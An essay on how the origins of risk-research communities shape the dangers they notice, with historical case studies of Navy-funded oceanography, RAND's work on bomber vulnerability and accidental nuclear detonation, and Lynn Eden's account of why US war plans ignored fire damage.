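# How the founding milieu of a risk-research community shapes which dangers it can see

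## How origins can shape what researchers notice, and how to test the claim

Some research communities study dangers that could kill millions of people or wreck whole societies. Each grew out of a founding milieu, meaning the funders, disciplines and social networks its first members drew on. Historians and sociologists of science have long argued that the circumstances in which a field begins influence what it later studies. In a community that studies danger, that influence would show in its threat model, which is its working account of what could go wrong, how, and who would be harmed. The community's origins could lead it to notice one danger early and overlook another for decades.

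We can compare four such communities. Nuclear strategy formed in the United States after 1945, when the military, especially the Air Force, began paying civilian economists, mathematicians and physicists to think about atomic war. Futures studies, the systematic study of what may happen and what people might want to happen, took shape in the United States and Western Europe in the 1950s and 1960s. Environmental risk research followed the protests over pollution and nuclear power that spread from about 1965. In 1982, the philosopher Ian Hacking noted in The New York Review of Books that its practitioners mostly traced their profession to a 1969 paper by Chauncey Starr. AI safety researchers chiefly study advanced AI systems that pursue the wrong aims, that people misuse, or that nobody can control. Their community began around 2000 as a small circle of writers and donors and became an established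 field in the mid-2010s.

### Why a beginning might last

An essay the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe wrote in the 1960s, reprinted in 1986 as *Social structure and the founding of organizations*, suggests why it could still matter decades later who paid a research community's first salaries. Founders can only use the organizational forms that their society makes possible at the time. A form that works tends to last, partly because it keeps working and partly because custom and vested interest protect it. His example is the building trade, which still largely combines specialized craftsmen, subcontractors, craft unions and contracts with customers. This arrangement arose in European cities before the industrial revolution, and it needed dense settlement, enforceable contracts and workers free to change employers.

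A field that still uses its founders' methods after fifty years may be stuck in a habit, or the methods may be good. Stinchcombe gives both reasons for persistence, but only habit is a cause for concern. *Social structure and organizations* (2000) also excludes from its definition of organizations groups with many purposes, such as families and ethnic groups, and temporary arrangements for a short-run goal. A think tank counts as an organization in this sense, but a whole research field, with dozens of employers and no single goal, fits only by analogy.

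He was also writing about the structure of organizations, not what their members notice. Linking the two requires a further mechanism, and four are plausible.

### Four channels

Funders choose which questions to support, without having to dictate an answer or even a project. No funder can pay for everything, and a choice repeated for twenty years leaves some topics with laboratories and students and others with neither. But a study's funding source alone proves little. *Acceptable Risk*, a study of how to decide which hazards to tolerate, was funded by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission through the nuclear division of Union Carbide. Hacking still judged it an independent assessment, though he thought it placed rather too much emphasis on quick decisions.

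Disciplines supply methods, and a method fits some dangers better than others. In *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compared how particle physicists and molecular biologists treat evidence. The physicists rarely dealt directly with what they were looking for. In one search for the top quark, they expected about 40 real events among six million candidate signals, so they spent most of their time studying their detector and how it could mislead them. They told her that a measurement means nothing until someone combines it with theory and simulation. The biologists worked by what she calls blind variation, trying versions of a procedure and keeping whichever succeeded. The physicists also had a respectable way to publish a failure to find something, which was to calculate a limit, a range of masses within which the particle probably does not exist.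 A field without that custom may have little to show for a careful search that finds nothing.

Knorr Cetina later called such arrangements epistemic cultures, "cultures that create and warrant knowledge". Kruse and Silvast, in *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures*, report that her attempt to turn the idea into a diagnosis of modern society drew criticism and found few followers. They also note that she did not at first discuss how epistemic cultures interact. That omission matters for the study of danger because later entrants, people who join the study of a danger after its founding, often carry one epistemic culture into another. Other scholars have since studied such encounters. But evidence that two fields work differently is not enough to show that either one missed a danger.

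Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a network of people who share values and ways of producing knowledge about a problem. Such networks decide whom to hire and whom to believe. The boldest account of how groups pick their dangers is *Risk and Culture*, in which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argue that groups focus on dangers that help hold the group together. They give the example of a people in Zaire who live with fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but single out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning for worry. In their account, a voluntary group of equals has little authority to keep its members, so it relies on a vast threat from a corrupt outside world to keep them together. Tansey and O'Riordan (1999), in *Cultural theory and risk*, explain that a bigger danger creates a stronger bond. An organization with ranks worries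 more about disorder and about changes to its own structure.

Hacking objected that some pollution is real. The Hima, cattle herders in Uganda, believe that anyone who eats vegetables and then drinks milk too soon will harm the cows, but this does the cows no harm. Most industrial pollutants do cause discomfort or disease, and *Risk and Culture* does not emphasize that difference. Hacking also thought the theory was poorly tested, and later surveys have given it little support. Tansey and O'Riordan describe one in which the highest correlation between people's cultural outlook and their ratings of risks was 0.34, and only 14% of the sample clearly fitted one of the theory's types. They reply that questionnaires for individuals are a poor test of a theory about groups. That is fair, but it leaves the theory with many anecdotes and few tests. Hacking also noticed that Douglas and Wildavsky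 could have concluded, but did not, that if technology keeps producing new dangers, a society may need a steady supply of outsider groups to force them into view.

Finally, the people who bear a harm may be absent when researchers set the agenda. Undone science is research that an affected group asks for but nobody funds or performs. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) develops the idea through four case studies. One concerns chlorinated chemicals around the Great Lakes, which regulators restricted only when someone could prove a particular substance harmful. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, a US–Canadian advisory body, argued that government should regulate the chemicals as a class, because there were tens and perhaps hundreds of thousands of them and testing each would never end. Industry had spent a century developing chlorine chemistry, while possible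 alternatives had gone undeveloped.

Pressure from outside can also stop research. In another of the four studies, based on interviews with 41 elite researchers, one would not work with primates for fear of animal-rights activists, and others said that campaigns for lifelong abstinence had made trials of controlled drinking taboo. Frickel and colleagues acknowledge that four cases, three of them about health and the environment, cannot establish how general the pattern is. Because the definition requires that somebody has asked for the research, a harm whose victims have not organized, or have not yet been born, may produce no undone science.

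### What counts as a blind spot

The term "blind spot" is best kept for clear failures to notice, where a community left a danger out of its work although it could have been noticed at the time. People also use the term when nobody could yet have known of the danger, in which case the community is not to blame. Sometimes they use it when a community saw the danger but ranked it low because it cared more about something else. Disagreement with that ranking is about values.

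The sociologist Matthias Gross, whose vocabulary Frickel and colleagues borrow, draws similar distinctions. He separates "nescience", where people do not know that there is anything to know, from gaps they know of and want to fill, and from knowledge they consider dangerous or not worth having. Frickel and colleagues point out that a movement and the scientists it criticizes may classify the same gap differently, with one side seeing a blind spot where the other sees a deliberate choice of priorities. Papers, budgets and minutes from the time can help settle which it was. If they contain a reason for setting the danger aside, the community ranked it low. If they contain none, a reason first offered thirty years later deserves some suspicion.

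### Testing a case

If the information was not available to researchers, their failure to notice a danger was ordinary ignorance. "Available" needs care, since a fact in a classified file is available to very few people.

One way to test the claim is to check whether people with other funders or other training saw the danger first. If two groups had access to the same facts and only one noticed the danger, the difference in their milieus is a plausible cause. The milieu of any one group explains little if everyone missed the danger.

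One way to test the claim is to check whether insiders also saw the danger. If they did, their training and their funders had not made it invisible to them, and the remaining question is why their colleagues did not listen.

One test is whether practice changed once somebody had shown the gap. A quick change suggests that people had just not been paying attention, while no change suggests conflicting interests or values, or what the sociologist Lynn Eden calls an organizational frame, an organization's settled view of what counts as a problem and as an acceptable solution.

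These tests are only as good as the choice of cases, and the cases people remember are a biased sample because they are the gaps that someone later exposed. If a community ignored twenty dangers and nineteen came to nothing, people remember the twentieth and give the community no credit for guessing right about the others. Gaps that are still hidden can't be included at all. Jeff Howard, who carried out the chlorine study, proposes that important undone science can stay unspoken until mainstream researchers face a challenger. If so, the known gaps are mostly the ones that had a challenger, and any collection of them will make outsiders look more perceptive than they are. An insider who quietly fixes a problem starts no dispute and leaves less evidence for historians to find.

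Hindsight makes these problems worse, because people who know how a story ended tend to overestimate how easily anyone could have foreseen it. Researchers can partly correct for this by relying more on documents from the time than on memoirs, and by looking just as hard for dangers that the founders saw before anyone else and for gaps that insiders found on their own.

### Measuring the effect of money

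Researchers have measured the effect well for one channel in one field, stakeholder funding in medicine. Stakeholder funding is research money from a body with an interest in the conclusions, such as a drug company that pays for a trial of its own drug. Most trial reports name the funder, and many trials address nearly the same question, so researchers can fairly compare trials with different funders. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that researchers in this area often treat industry money as if it were a medical treatment and the soundness of the research as the outcome.

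The standard reference is Cochrane's medical evidence review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), which combines 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored studies reported results favorable to the sponsor's product 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies favored a product, about 64 sponsored ones would. Favorable conclusions were 1.34 times as common (1.19 to 1.51), and the sponsored studies' conclusions agreed less often with their own results. The reviewers graded the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on side effects, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to be useful.

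The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual checks, and better on blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment, so sloppy methods do not explain the gap. The cause is something the standard checklists do not cover, perhaps the choice of a weak rival drug for comparison. Cochrane's reviewers conclude that sponsorship leads to the better results. That may go slightly too far, since nobody assigned sponsors at random and companies may back the products most likely to work.

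More recent figures are similar. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of the trials funded only by industry favored the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* reviewed 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics and similar ingredients. In that review, 32 of the 40 industry trials reached a positive conclusion, as did 7 of the 11 non-industry trials. The ratio between those rates is about 1.26, almost the same as Cochrane's, but the review found no significant link between funder and conclusion. A comparison with only 11 non-industry trials would usually miss a real difference of that size.

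All of this concerns how money biases the answers to questions that researchers asked, whereas a blind spot is a question they didn't ask. Each research community formed only once, so there is no control group for testing whether its origins caused its blind spots.

### What a historical case looks like

Historians have to work differently. A good model is Naomi Oreskes's *Science on a Mission* (2020), in which she examines whether US Navy money changed the content of oceanography. Before the Second World War, American oceanography was small, poorly funded and mostly confined to shallow coastal waters. Then the Navy needed to know about underwater sound and the deep-sea floor, and for several decades its research office was the field's only American patron, according to *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, in Issues in Science and Technology.

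Researchers learned a good deal about the ocean from Navy-funded work. The Navy paid people to study the thermocline, a layer where water temperature changes rapidly, because it interfered with sonar. Almost everyone else had ignored it, and the work led to a major model of how the deep ocean circulates. But scientists at large could not see classified data, and Watkins and Ohnesorge, in their review of *Science on a Mission*, count this secrecy among the barriers to the acceptance of plate tectonics.

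Military-funded oceanography almost entirely neglected sea life. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using Alvin, a Navy-funded research submarine, to study giant squid, but animals were not a Navy priority, as Science News recounts in *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*. This neglect was also convenient for the Navy because it discouraged research on the harm that Navy technology might do to marine animals. In the 1990s, physical oceanographers wanted to track ocean warming by sending loud pulses of sound through the water, and marine biologists and members of the public objected because they feared it would harm whales. The opposition surprised the oceanographers, who had no credible evidence to answer it.

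On these tests, the case strongly supports the view that the Navy's funding shaped what oceanographers overlooked. Deep-sea animals were on the agenda by 1965, but people with different training raised the alarm about sound. Insiders had also worried about the Navy's influence, but for other reasons. Some staff at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution rebelled because they thought the Navy was pulling it away from basic science. Practice changed when public and political pressure forced the sound project to investigate its effects on marine mammals before going ahead. A comparison with countries where navies did not pay for oceanography would make the evidence stronger.

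Some oceanographers funded by the Navy remember things differently, saying that program officers looked for able people and let them choose their own problems. Both accounts can be true, because a patron can shape a field by supporting many physicists and few biologists, without telling any of them what to study. Memory is also a poor guide here. Oreskes found that scientists later played down the military purposes of their work, and that most histories of Alvin skip its first three years, when it was used for strategic missions. Watkins and Ohnesorge conclude from this that a dominant funder can change what scientists sincerely report about their own motives, so asking them may not reveal the funder's influence.

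## RAND, the Air Force and the danger of surprise attack

In the 1950s many of the leading American nuclear strategists worked at or consulted for the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California, and the Air Force paid for most of their work. General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who led the Army Air Forces in the Second World War, had wanted to keep some of the civilian scientists who helped win it. Project RAND began in December 1945 under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, according to *RAND Corporation*, a short history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. In 1948 RAND separated from Douglas and became a nonprofit corporation. The Ford Foundation gave it an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which together provided $1 million in operating capital, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*.

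RAND grew out of wartime research, and its staff brought their methods with them. Physicists had built radar and the atomic bomb, and mathematicians had worked out better ways to aim bombs and hunt submarines. Andersson (2012), in *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World*, lists RAND's tools as computer simulation, game theory, nuclear physics and advanced mathematics. Economists were useful because the Air Force had a limited budget and a long list of things to buy. They compared whole combinations of aircraft, bases and supplies by what each could achieve for the same money, a method RAND called systems analysis. RAND also hired sociologists, political scientists and psychologists, but mostly put them in a separate division.

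In an anniversary volume, RAND (1996) credits its early successes to the Air Force's trust, which gave researchers access at every level and wide freedom to choose their goals. Institutions tend to speak well of their patrons, so this account may be too generous. But RAND did use that freedom in its most famous early study to replace the question the Air Force had asked.

### The bombers on the ground

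In the summer of 1951 the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters staff, asked RAND about overseas bases for the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the force that would carry out a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. By the usual account, it wanted the cheapest way to acquire, build and maintain them. The question went to Albert Wohlstetter, who had trained in mathematical logic and worked with RAND's economists. He thought construction costs mattered less than what would happen to the bombers once a war started. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) therefore compared whole systems of bases by the cost of destroying a given set of targets while the Soviet Union was attacking the bombers.

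The RAND analysts began with four distances: from a base to its targets, to the best points for entering Soviet airspace, to its supplies in the United States, and to the places from which Soviet bombers could attack it. The first two favored bases near the Soviet Union. The main American bomber, the B-47, could reach a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refueling, but bases in the United States were 3,300 to more than 6,000 miles from the targets. Tankers could close the gap, but a system that reached 3,600 miles cost three times as much as one that reached 1,750, and one that reached 5,200 miles cost ten times as much.

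The fourth distance favored faraway bases. Under the plan Wohlstetter started from, nearly all the combat-ready B-47s would fly overseas when war began and operate from about 70 bases. Most of these were within 100 miles of the sea, and crews would have too little warning to take off. A small number of atomic bombs could destroy most of the bombers there. Bases in the United States were also vulnerable. If the Soviet Union aimed 120 bombs at SAC, it could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers if the bases had too little warning, but under 20 percent if they had enough.

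Nobody at RAND knew how many bombs the Soviet Union would have by 1956, so Wohlstetter varied the number and looked for a system that would work across the range. Against 30 bombs, bombers at well-defended forward bases did moderately well. Against 120, the same system cost as much as flying the bombers from the United States with tankers, the expensive option he had already rejected. Moving the overseas bases farther back was worst, because the bombers needed more refueling and were still vulnerable.

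He recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and landing them abroad only to refuel, for two or three hours at the bases nearest Soviet territory. Such a base would probably be empty if the Soviets attacked it. Refueling bases added about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a wing of bombers, while running the wing from overseas added more than 50 percent to its peacetime cost.

The study also changed what the Air Force counted, from bombers purchased to bombers that survived to fight. Better defenses for the overseas bases raised the cost of each bomber purchased by 30 percent but cut the cost of each surviving bomber by 35 percent, so they would have looked like a waste of money to a planner who considered only the size of the force.

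General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked RAND to speed up the work in 1952, and its researchers briefed the Air Staff and several commands. By 1954 the Air Force had adopted refueling bases for some of its medium bombers. Wohlstetter and colleagues acknowledged that the Air Force was already moving in this direction. SAC had a plan for evacuating its American bases, and its heavy bombers were already supposed to start from home and use overseas bases only as stops. But the change was incomplete, and RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) warned that a well-planned surprise attack could still prevent a sizable American reply. It proposed some fifty measures, which would cost about 5 percent of planned spending on SAC and its defense.

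### What RAND saw, and how much its origins explain

The 1956 report describes a military blind spot. In some war games, even at the highest levels, SAC struck back with devastating force after the Soviet Union had laid waste to the United States, and officers took comfort from this. But the organizers had usually fixed the amount of warning in advance, and had often sent the imaginary attackers straight into American defenses because the games were meant to exercise those defenses. A real attacker would fly around them. RAND complained that such games could not measure how SAC would fare against a "sensible, uncooperative enemy". Mathematicians and economists who used game theory habitually asked what an opponent's best move would be, so their training plausibly helped them see the problem.

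They were not alone. The same report cites several studies of SAC's vulnerability, including work by the Air Defense Command in 1953 and by the Air Force's own operations analysts in 1954. Some people in uniform, with the same patron and access to the same secrets, had seen the problem at about the same time. The contrast with people outside the military world is sharper. Wohlstetter's 1958 RAND paper, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, attributes the belief that two nuclear powers would automatically deter each other to Winston Churchill, the physicist P. M. S. Blackett and the sociologist Raymond Aron, among others. The diplomat George Kennan called the American concern about surprise attack obsessive. Wohlstetter was describing his opponents, so this is not a neutral survey.

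RAND told the Air Force, its patron, that the service's plans were dangerous, and took no position on whether it needed more B-52s, the new heavy bomber. If the Air Force's money still biased the work, the bias could lie in RAND's assumption that the Soviet Union might well attack if it could win by doing so. RAND's researchers defended this assumption by pointing to Pearl Harbor. In November 1941 American staff officers thought an attack too risky for Japan, while Japanese planners, who mostly put their chances at below even, decided to go ahead. The example, from research by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, Albert's wife, shows that governments sometimes take such risks, but not that the Soviet government was about to. In 1956 RAND expected the Soviet Union to have intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. In September 1961, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers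 to between 10 and 25. SAC's vulnerability was real, but the force that could exploit it grew more slowly than many Americans had feared.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Vulnerable bombers create a second danger, because a government that expects to lose them has a reason to use them first. The economist Thomas Schelling worked on this problem at RAND. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he asked whether two rational governments could end up in a war that neither wanted because each feared that the other would strike first out of fear.

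A table with invented numbers makes the problem clearer. Higher numbers are better, and the American result comes first in each pair.

| | Soviet Union waits | Soviet Union strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **United States waits** | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **United States strikes** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both governments like peace best. If the United States is sure that the Soviet Union will wait, it should wait too, for a payoff of 10 rather than 6. If it is sure that the Soviet Union will strike, it should strike, for a payoff of 3 rather than 0. If it is unsure, the choice depends on the probability *p* that it assigns to a Soviet strike. Waiting is worth 10(1 − *p*) on average and striking is worth 6(1 − *p*) + 3*p*, so waiting is better as long as *p* is below 4/7, or about 57 percent. The Soviet government makes the same calculation, so each government must also estimate how likely the other thinks it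 is to strike.

If both sides protect their bombers, striking first gains less, say 4 instead of 6, and being struck first is less disastrous, say 2 instead of 0. The threshold rises to 6/7, or about 86 percent, so it takes much more fear to start a war. Americans are therefore safer if Soviet bombers are safe too, which is an odd conclusion for a military adviser to reach.

Schelling found it surprisingly hard to derive fear of attack from logic alone. If both sides prefer peace and each knows the other does too, neither has reason to fear attack. He had to add some chance that a side would attack for no good reason, or a warning system that made mistakes, before each side's fear could increase the other's. He had trained as a Keynesian economist, and he treated the two countries rather like an economy that may either settle after a shock or run out of control.

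False alarms were part of the theory from early on. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling pointed out that a warning system can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and that for the same money, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. He applied this to accidental war in a magazine article later that year, *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, where he wrote: "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." In his view, a false alarm was dangerous mainly when leaders believed they had to act at once, so the remedy was a force that could survive an attack and let them wait. His example was keeping some bombers in the air at all times, which might cause more accidents but could still make accidental war less likely, because leaders would be under less pressure to launch the rest.

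He also admitted that novelists were ahead of the analysts. He found *Red Alert*, Peter Bryant's thriller about an American general who starts a nuclear attack on his own initiative, more thoughtful than any nonfiction on how a war might start. He was impressed by its attention to the system rather than to personalities.

The physicist Herman Kahn, RAND's best-known writer on nuclear war, went further than Schelling in examining what would happen if deterrence failed. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he tabulated possible outcomes for the United States, from 2 million dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. Many readers were appalled. Kahn replied that the differences between these outcomes mattered, and that refusing to think about them would not prevent any of them. In *Thinking about the Unthinkable* (1962) he listed inadvertent war among the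 main ways a war could begin. He later used the same kind of scenario in civilian forecasting, for which RAND colleagues developed the Delphi questionnaire.

### What a single player leaves out

Schelling's table represents each country as one player with one set of preferences, which leaves out that an air force is tens of thousands of people with different jobs, superiors and information. Some of the remedies for surprise attack gave those people more chances to make a mistake. Wohlstetter and colleagues had proposed that unknown aircraft on American radar should trigger SAC's evacuation automatically, with a threshold that might send the bombers off two or three times a year. They saw this as useful practice, and they sensibly wanted to keep the evacuation plan separate from the attack plan. Wohlstetter also usually gets credit for the "fail-safe" rule, under which bombers that take off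 on a warning turn back unless they receive a further order.

By the late 1950s SAC was keeping some of its bombers fueled, loaded and ready around the clock. At first some carried older bombs with the nuclear core already inside the bomb, held in a mechanism that would insert it during flight. William Stevens, a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designed the electrical systems of American nuclear weapons, found this worrying. According to his *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001), the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for the weapons, did not know about it. A model that treats the United States as a single actor deciding how ready to be cannot represent this kind of ignorance between its agencies.

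In 1960 Schelling wrote that bombs had fallen out of aircraft in peacetime but that nobody had shown a fall could make one explode. On January 24, 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs of about four megatons each. One of them went through most of its normal arming sequence as it fell. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, found in Sandia's reports that a single switch, still in its safe position, had prevented the explosion.

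The political scientist Scott Sagan made the fullest study of how the nuclear forces handled such dangers. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he tested two theories against each other, using declassified command histories, accident reports and interviews with people who had served. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that have complicated interactions between their parts and leave little time to recover. He added that backup devices may even increase the danger by making the system harder to understand. Researchers who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control were more hopeful. They thought, in what became known as high reliability theory, that organizations could run dangerous technologies almost without accidents if leaders put safety first, built in backups, trained people constantly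 and learned from mistakes.

SAC had handled thousands of weapons for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to support the hopeful theory, but Sagan found a more troubling record. On the night of October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. Alarms also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the system was wired wrongly and instead sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there were to be no drills during the crisis, so they believed that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

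Another of his cases bears on Schelling's example of bombers in the air. In the 1960s SAC kept a B-52 circling near Thule, Greenland, to watch over an early-warning radar there. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a cable had failed. In January 1968 the cabin of one such bomber caught fire, and it crashed on the ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar, SAC could have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber at the same moment, which is roughly what an attack would have looked like. The planners had not considered that the aircraft might cause a false alarm.

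Sagan concluded that the evidence favored Perrow. He also found that officers had reasons to play down mistakes, so the organization often failed to learn from them. Defenders of the hopeful theory can answer that somebody did stop the fighters, and that a near miss may show that the safeguards worked. The incidents fit both readings, and no number of near misses can settle how close the worst ones came to disaster. Sagan was also looking for failures, and he used only American records. His evidence better supports the narrower claim that these organizations regularly did things their leaders had neither ordered nor imagined. Decades later, RAND researchers reported that the United States still did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

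It is less clear that the strategists should have known. Much of this information was in reports that the commands kept to themselves, and even people with clearances did not see all of it. Outside critics had even less information. In the early 1960s, Goldstein and Miller wrote in *Accidental War* that there were no experts on the subject, only students who read the newspapers and RAND's reports.

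### The language of the strategists

Carol Cohn, a social scientist, proposed that the strategists' vocabulary helped keep some things out of view. In the summer of 1984 she attended a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons for college teachers. She then spent a year among the staff of a university center for defense and arms control, which she described in "Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals", published in the journal *Signs* in 1987. The men she met were often likable and humane, and they talked about "clean bombs" and "surgical strikes". She came to think that their language was mainly about weapons. In one discussion of a missile exchange, the attacker ended up "worse off" than the victim because it had used up more warheads, although the bombs had hit the victim's country. Her hosts treated her as ignorant when she spoke ordinary English and took her seriously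 once she learned the technical terms, but she found it hard to express her concerns in those terms, which did not include "peace".

Wohlstetter's measure of success, the cost of destroying 80 percent of a set of industrial targets, is weapon-centered in the same way. Still, Cohn's article is weak evidence about RAND's founding. She observed one center, which she did not name, almost forty years after RAND began, and she had no comparison group, such as engineers or surgeons, who also talk coolly about terrible things. She shows how newcomers learned what they could say, but not that the language caused anyone to miss a danger they would otherwise have noticed. Kahn could also describe 160 million deaths in plain words.

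### The RAND study of accidental detonation

RAND itself produced the strongest counterexample to the view that its origins limited which dangers its researchers could see. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) examined how a weapon might go off through a mechanical failure, a mistake or the act of a disturbed or disloyal person. It proposed locks on the weapons and wider use of sensors that would keep a warhead from arming in the wrong conditions. Iklé worked for the same institute as Wohlstetter, in the same decade and with the same patron.

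In *We Were Lucky After Hiroshima*, Iklé (2005) recalled that he had recommended coded locks and a rule that two people should always be in charge of critical controls, and that General Curtis LeMay quickly had every recommendation carried out. The documents suggest slower progress. Sandia's safety engineers were still recommending a two-person rule and coded controls in October 1961, according to the National Security Archive. Coded locks came into use from 1962, though not on naval weapons (encyclopedia entry, *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*). Stevens nevertheless credits the study with drawing national attention to the risk and helping lead to formal screening of people in sensitive jobs, and says it may contain the first description of the coded lock.

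The people who had to use the safety devices did not always welcome them. When Sandia's engineers described their new sensors as "goofproofers", Air Force officers bluntly replied that they had no goof-offs. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later claimed that SAC had accepted locks on its missiles but let everyone know the combination. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence?* quotes his account of telling this to Robert McNamara, who had insisted on the locks as secretary of defense and was outraged. The Air Force has disputed the story.

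Training may explain why Iklé saw a danger the game theorists did not stress. He was a sociologist who had studied how cities cope with bombing, and he worked with Gerald Aronson, a psychiatrist, and Albert Madansky, a statistician. A psychiatrist is more likely than an economist to ask what a disturbed airman might do with a bomb.

But other people had found the danger first. The electrical engineer Donald Quarles, a former president of Sandia, began to worry about nuclear safety in early 1957, when he was secretary of the Air Force. A board under a Navy captain, William Klee, then examined 14 weapon projects and made 18 recommendations within about seven weeks. The same year Sandia produced a report on how much risk of accidental detonation was acceptable. It was based on the premise that the expected deaths could match those from hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes, which Hellman declines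 to endorse in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*. In January 1958, nine months before Iklé's study appeared, an Air Force safety group recorded that anyone who knew a warhead's circuits could set it off with a little equipment and time. A Sandia engineer, Bob Peurifoy, responded by adding a switch that would close only when it sensed the motion of a missile in flight.

These people were mostly engineers and officers who had to build, store or handle the weapons, and that seems to have mattered at least as much as any academic discipline. Stevens credits Lieutenant Colonel John Rawlings, a logistics officer in the early Air Force safety group, with realizing that no device could make the weapons safe enough by itself and that safety also depended on the behavior of the people handling them. This is the point one would most expect to come from a sociologist or a psychiatrist.

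## Why US nuclear war plans left out fire damage

The planners who chose targets for American nuclear weapons calculated the damage each bomb's blast would cause but not the damage from fire, although fire had destroyed much of Hiroshima. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden, a sociologist at Stanford University, asks why they left fire out for more than half a century. Drawing on declassified documents and interviews, the book is a detailed study of how an organization's history can leave a gap in its knowledge.

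Eden attributes the omission of fire damage to an organizational frame. A frame, as she defines it, settles what counts as a problem, how people represent it, which strategies they use on it, and what counts as an acceptable solution. She borrowed the idea from Wiebe Bijker, who had applied it to communities of engineers and inventors. In *Response to My Critics*, Eden (2006) says she starts instead with an organization's history and goals, because these lead it to recruit some kinds of specialist and not others.

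### Blast and fire

A nuclear explosion does damage by pressure and by heat. The heat arrives first, as a flash of light that can set fire to curtains and paper miles away. The blast wave follows and starts more fires by breaking gas lines and overturning stoves. When many fires start at once over a wide area, the hot air above them rises and pulls in air from the edges at hurricane force. This is called a mass fire or, more commonly, a firestorm. Unlike a mass fire, the fires that destroyed London and Chicago spread from place to place along a moving front.

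As bombs get more powerful, the range at which they start fires grows faster than the range of their blast damage. The physicist Theodore Postol explains why in *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas* (1986). Blast energy fills a volume, so the distance at which it produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of the bomb's yield. Heat spreads over the surface of a sphere, so its range grows with the square root. A bomb 64 times as powerful therefore has 4 times the blast range and, ignoring haze, 8 times the heat range.

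Postol's main example is a one-megaton bomb that explodes between 6,500 and 8,000 feet above a city on a clear day. Four miles away, the blast would still knock down a wooden house. The fire zone would extend about 7.5 miles, where the flash could ignite light fabrics and the blast could still break interior walls. That zone would cover about 175 square miles, three and a half times the roughly 50 square miles within the four-mile radius. Postol calls the fire zone's outer edge highly speculative.

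In *City on Fire*, a magazine article based on the first chapter of her book, Eden (2004) imagines a 300-kiloton bomb exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. In tens of minutes, a mass fire would cover everything within 3.5 to 4.6 miles, an area of about 40 to 65 square miles. The 15-kiloton bomb dropped on Hiroshima burned out 4.4 square miles. In a 2005 article for the American Physical Society's *Physics & Society*, Eden limits her claim to weapons of roughly 100 kilotons or more, used in or near cities. For these, she writes, fire damage would usually extend two to five times as far as blast damage.

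### How the Air Force came to measure blast

Before the Second World War, American air officers planned to win by destroying particular factories and other installations an enemy needed to fight. The organizational theorist Karl Weick (2005), in his review of Eden's *Whole World on Fire*, lists the reasons she found for this preference. Americans disliked the idea of bombing civilians, and the fashion for industrial efficiency had made factories look important. The airmen had also practiced hitting ships, and they belonged to an army that prized marksmanship. The British preferred to bomb whole cities at night, when their aircraft were safer, and quickly learned the value of incendiary bombs, as Graham Spinardi (2005) notes in another review. Precision bombing called for high explosives, so American analysts learned to predict blast.

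After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey studied the damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Its reports described the fires in detail, but its instructions were to measure blast, and some of its writers complained that fire had made this harder. Air Force intelligence analysts then made the study of blast routine, and by the early 1950s they had a system of vulnerability numbers that rated how well each kind of structure withstood blast. The civil engineers who helped develop it, such as Nathan Newmark of the University of Illinois, were outstanding in their field but had no training in predicting fire. No comparable fire experts joined them.

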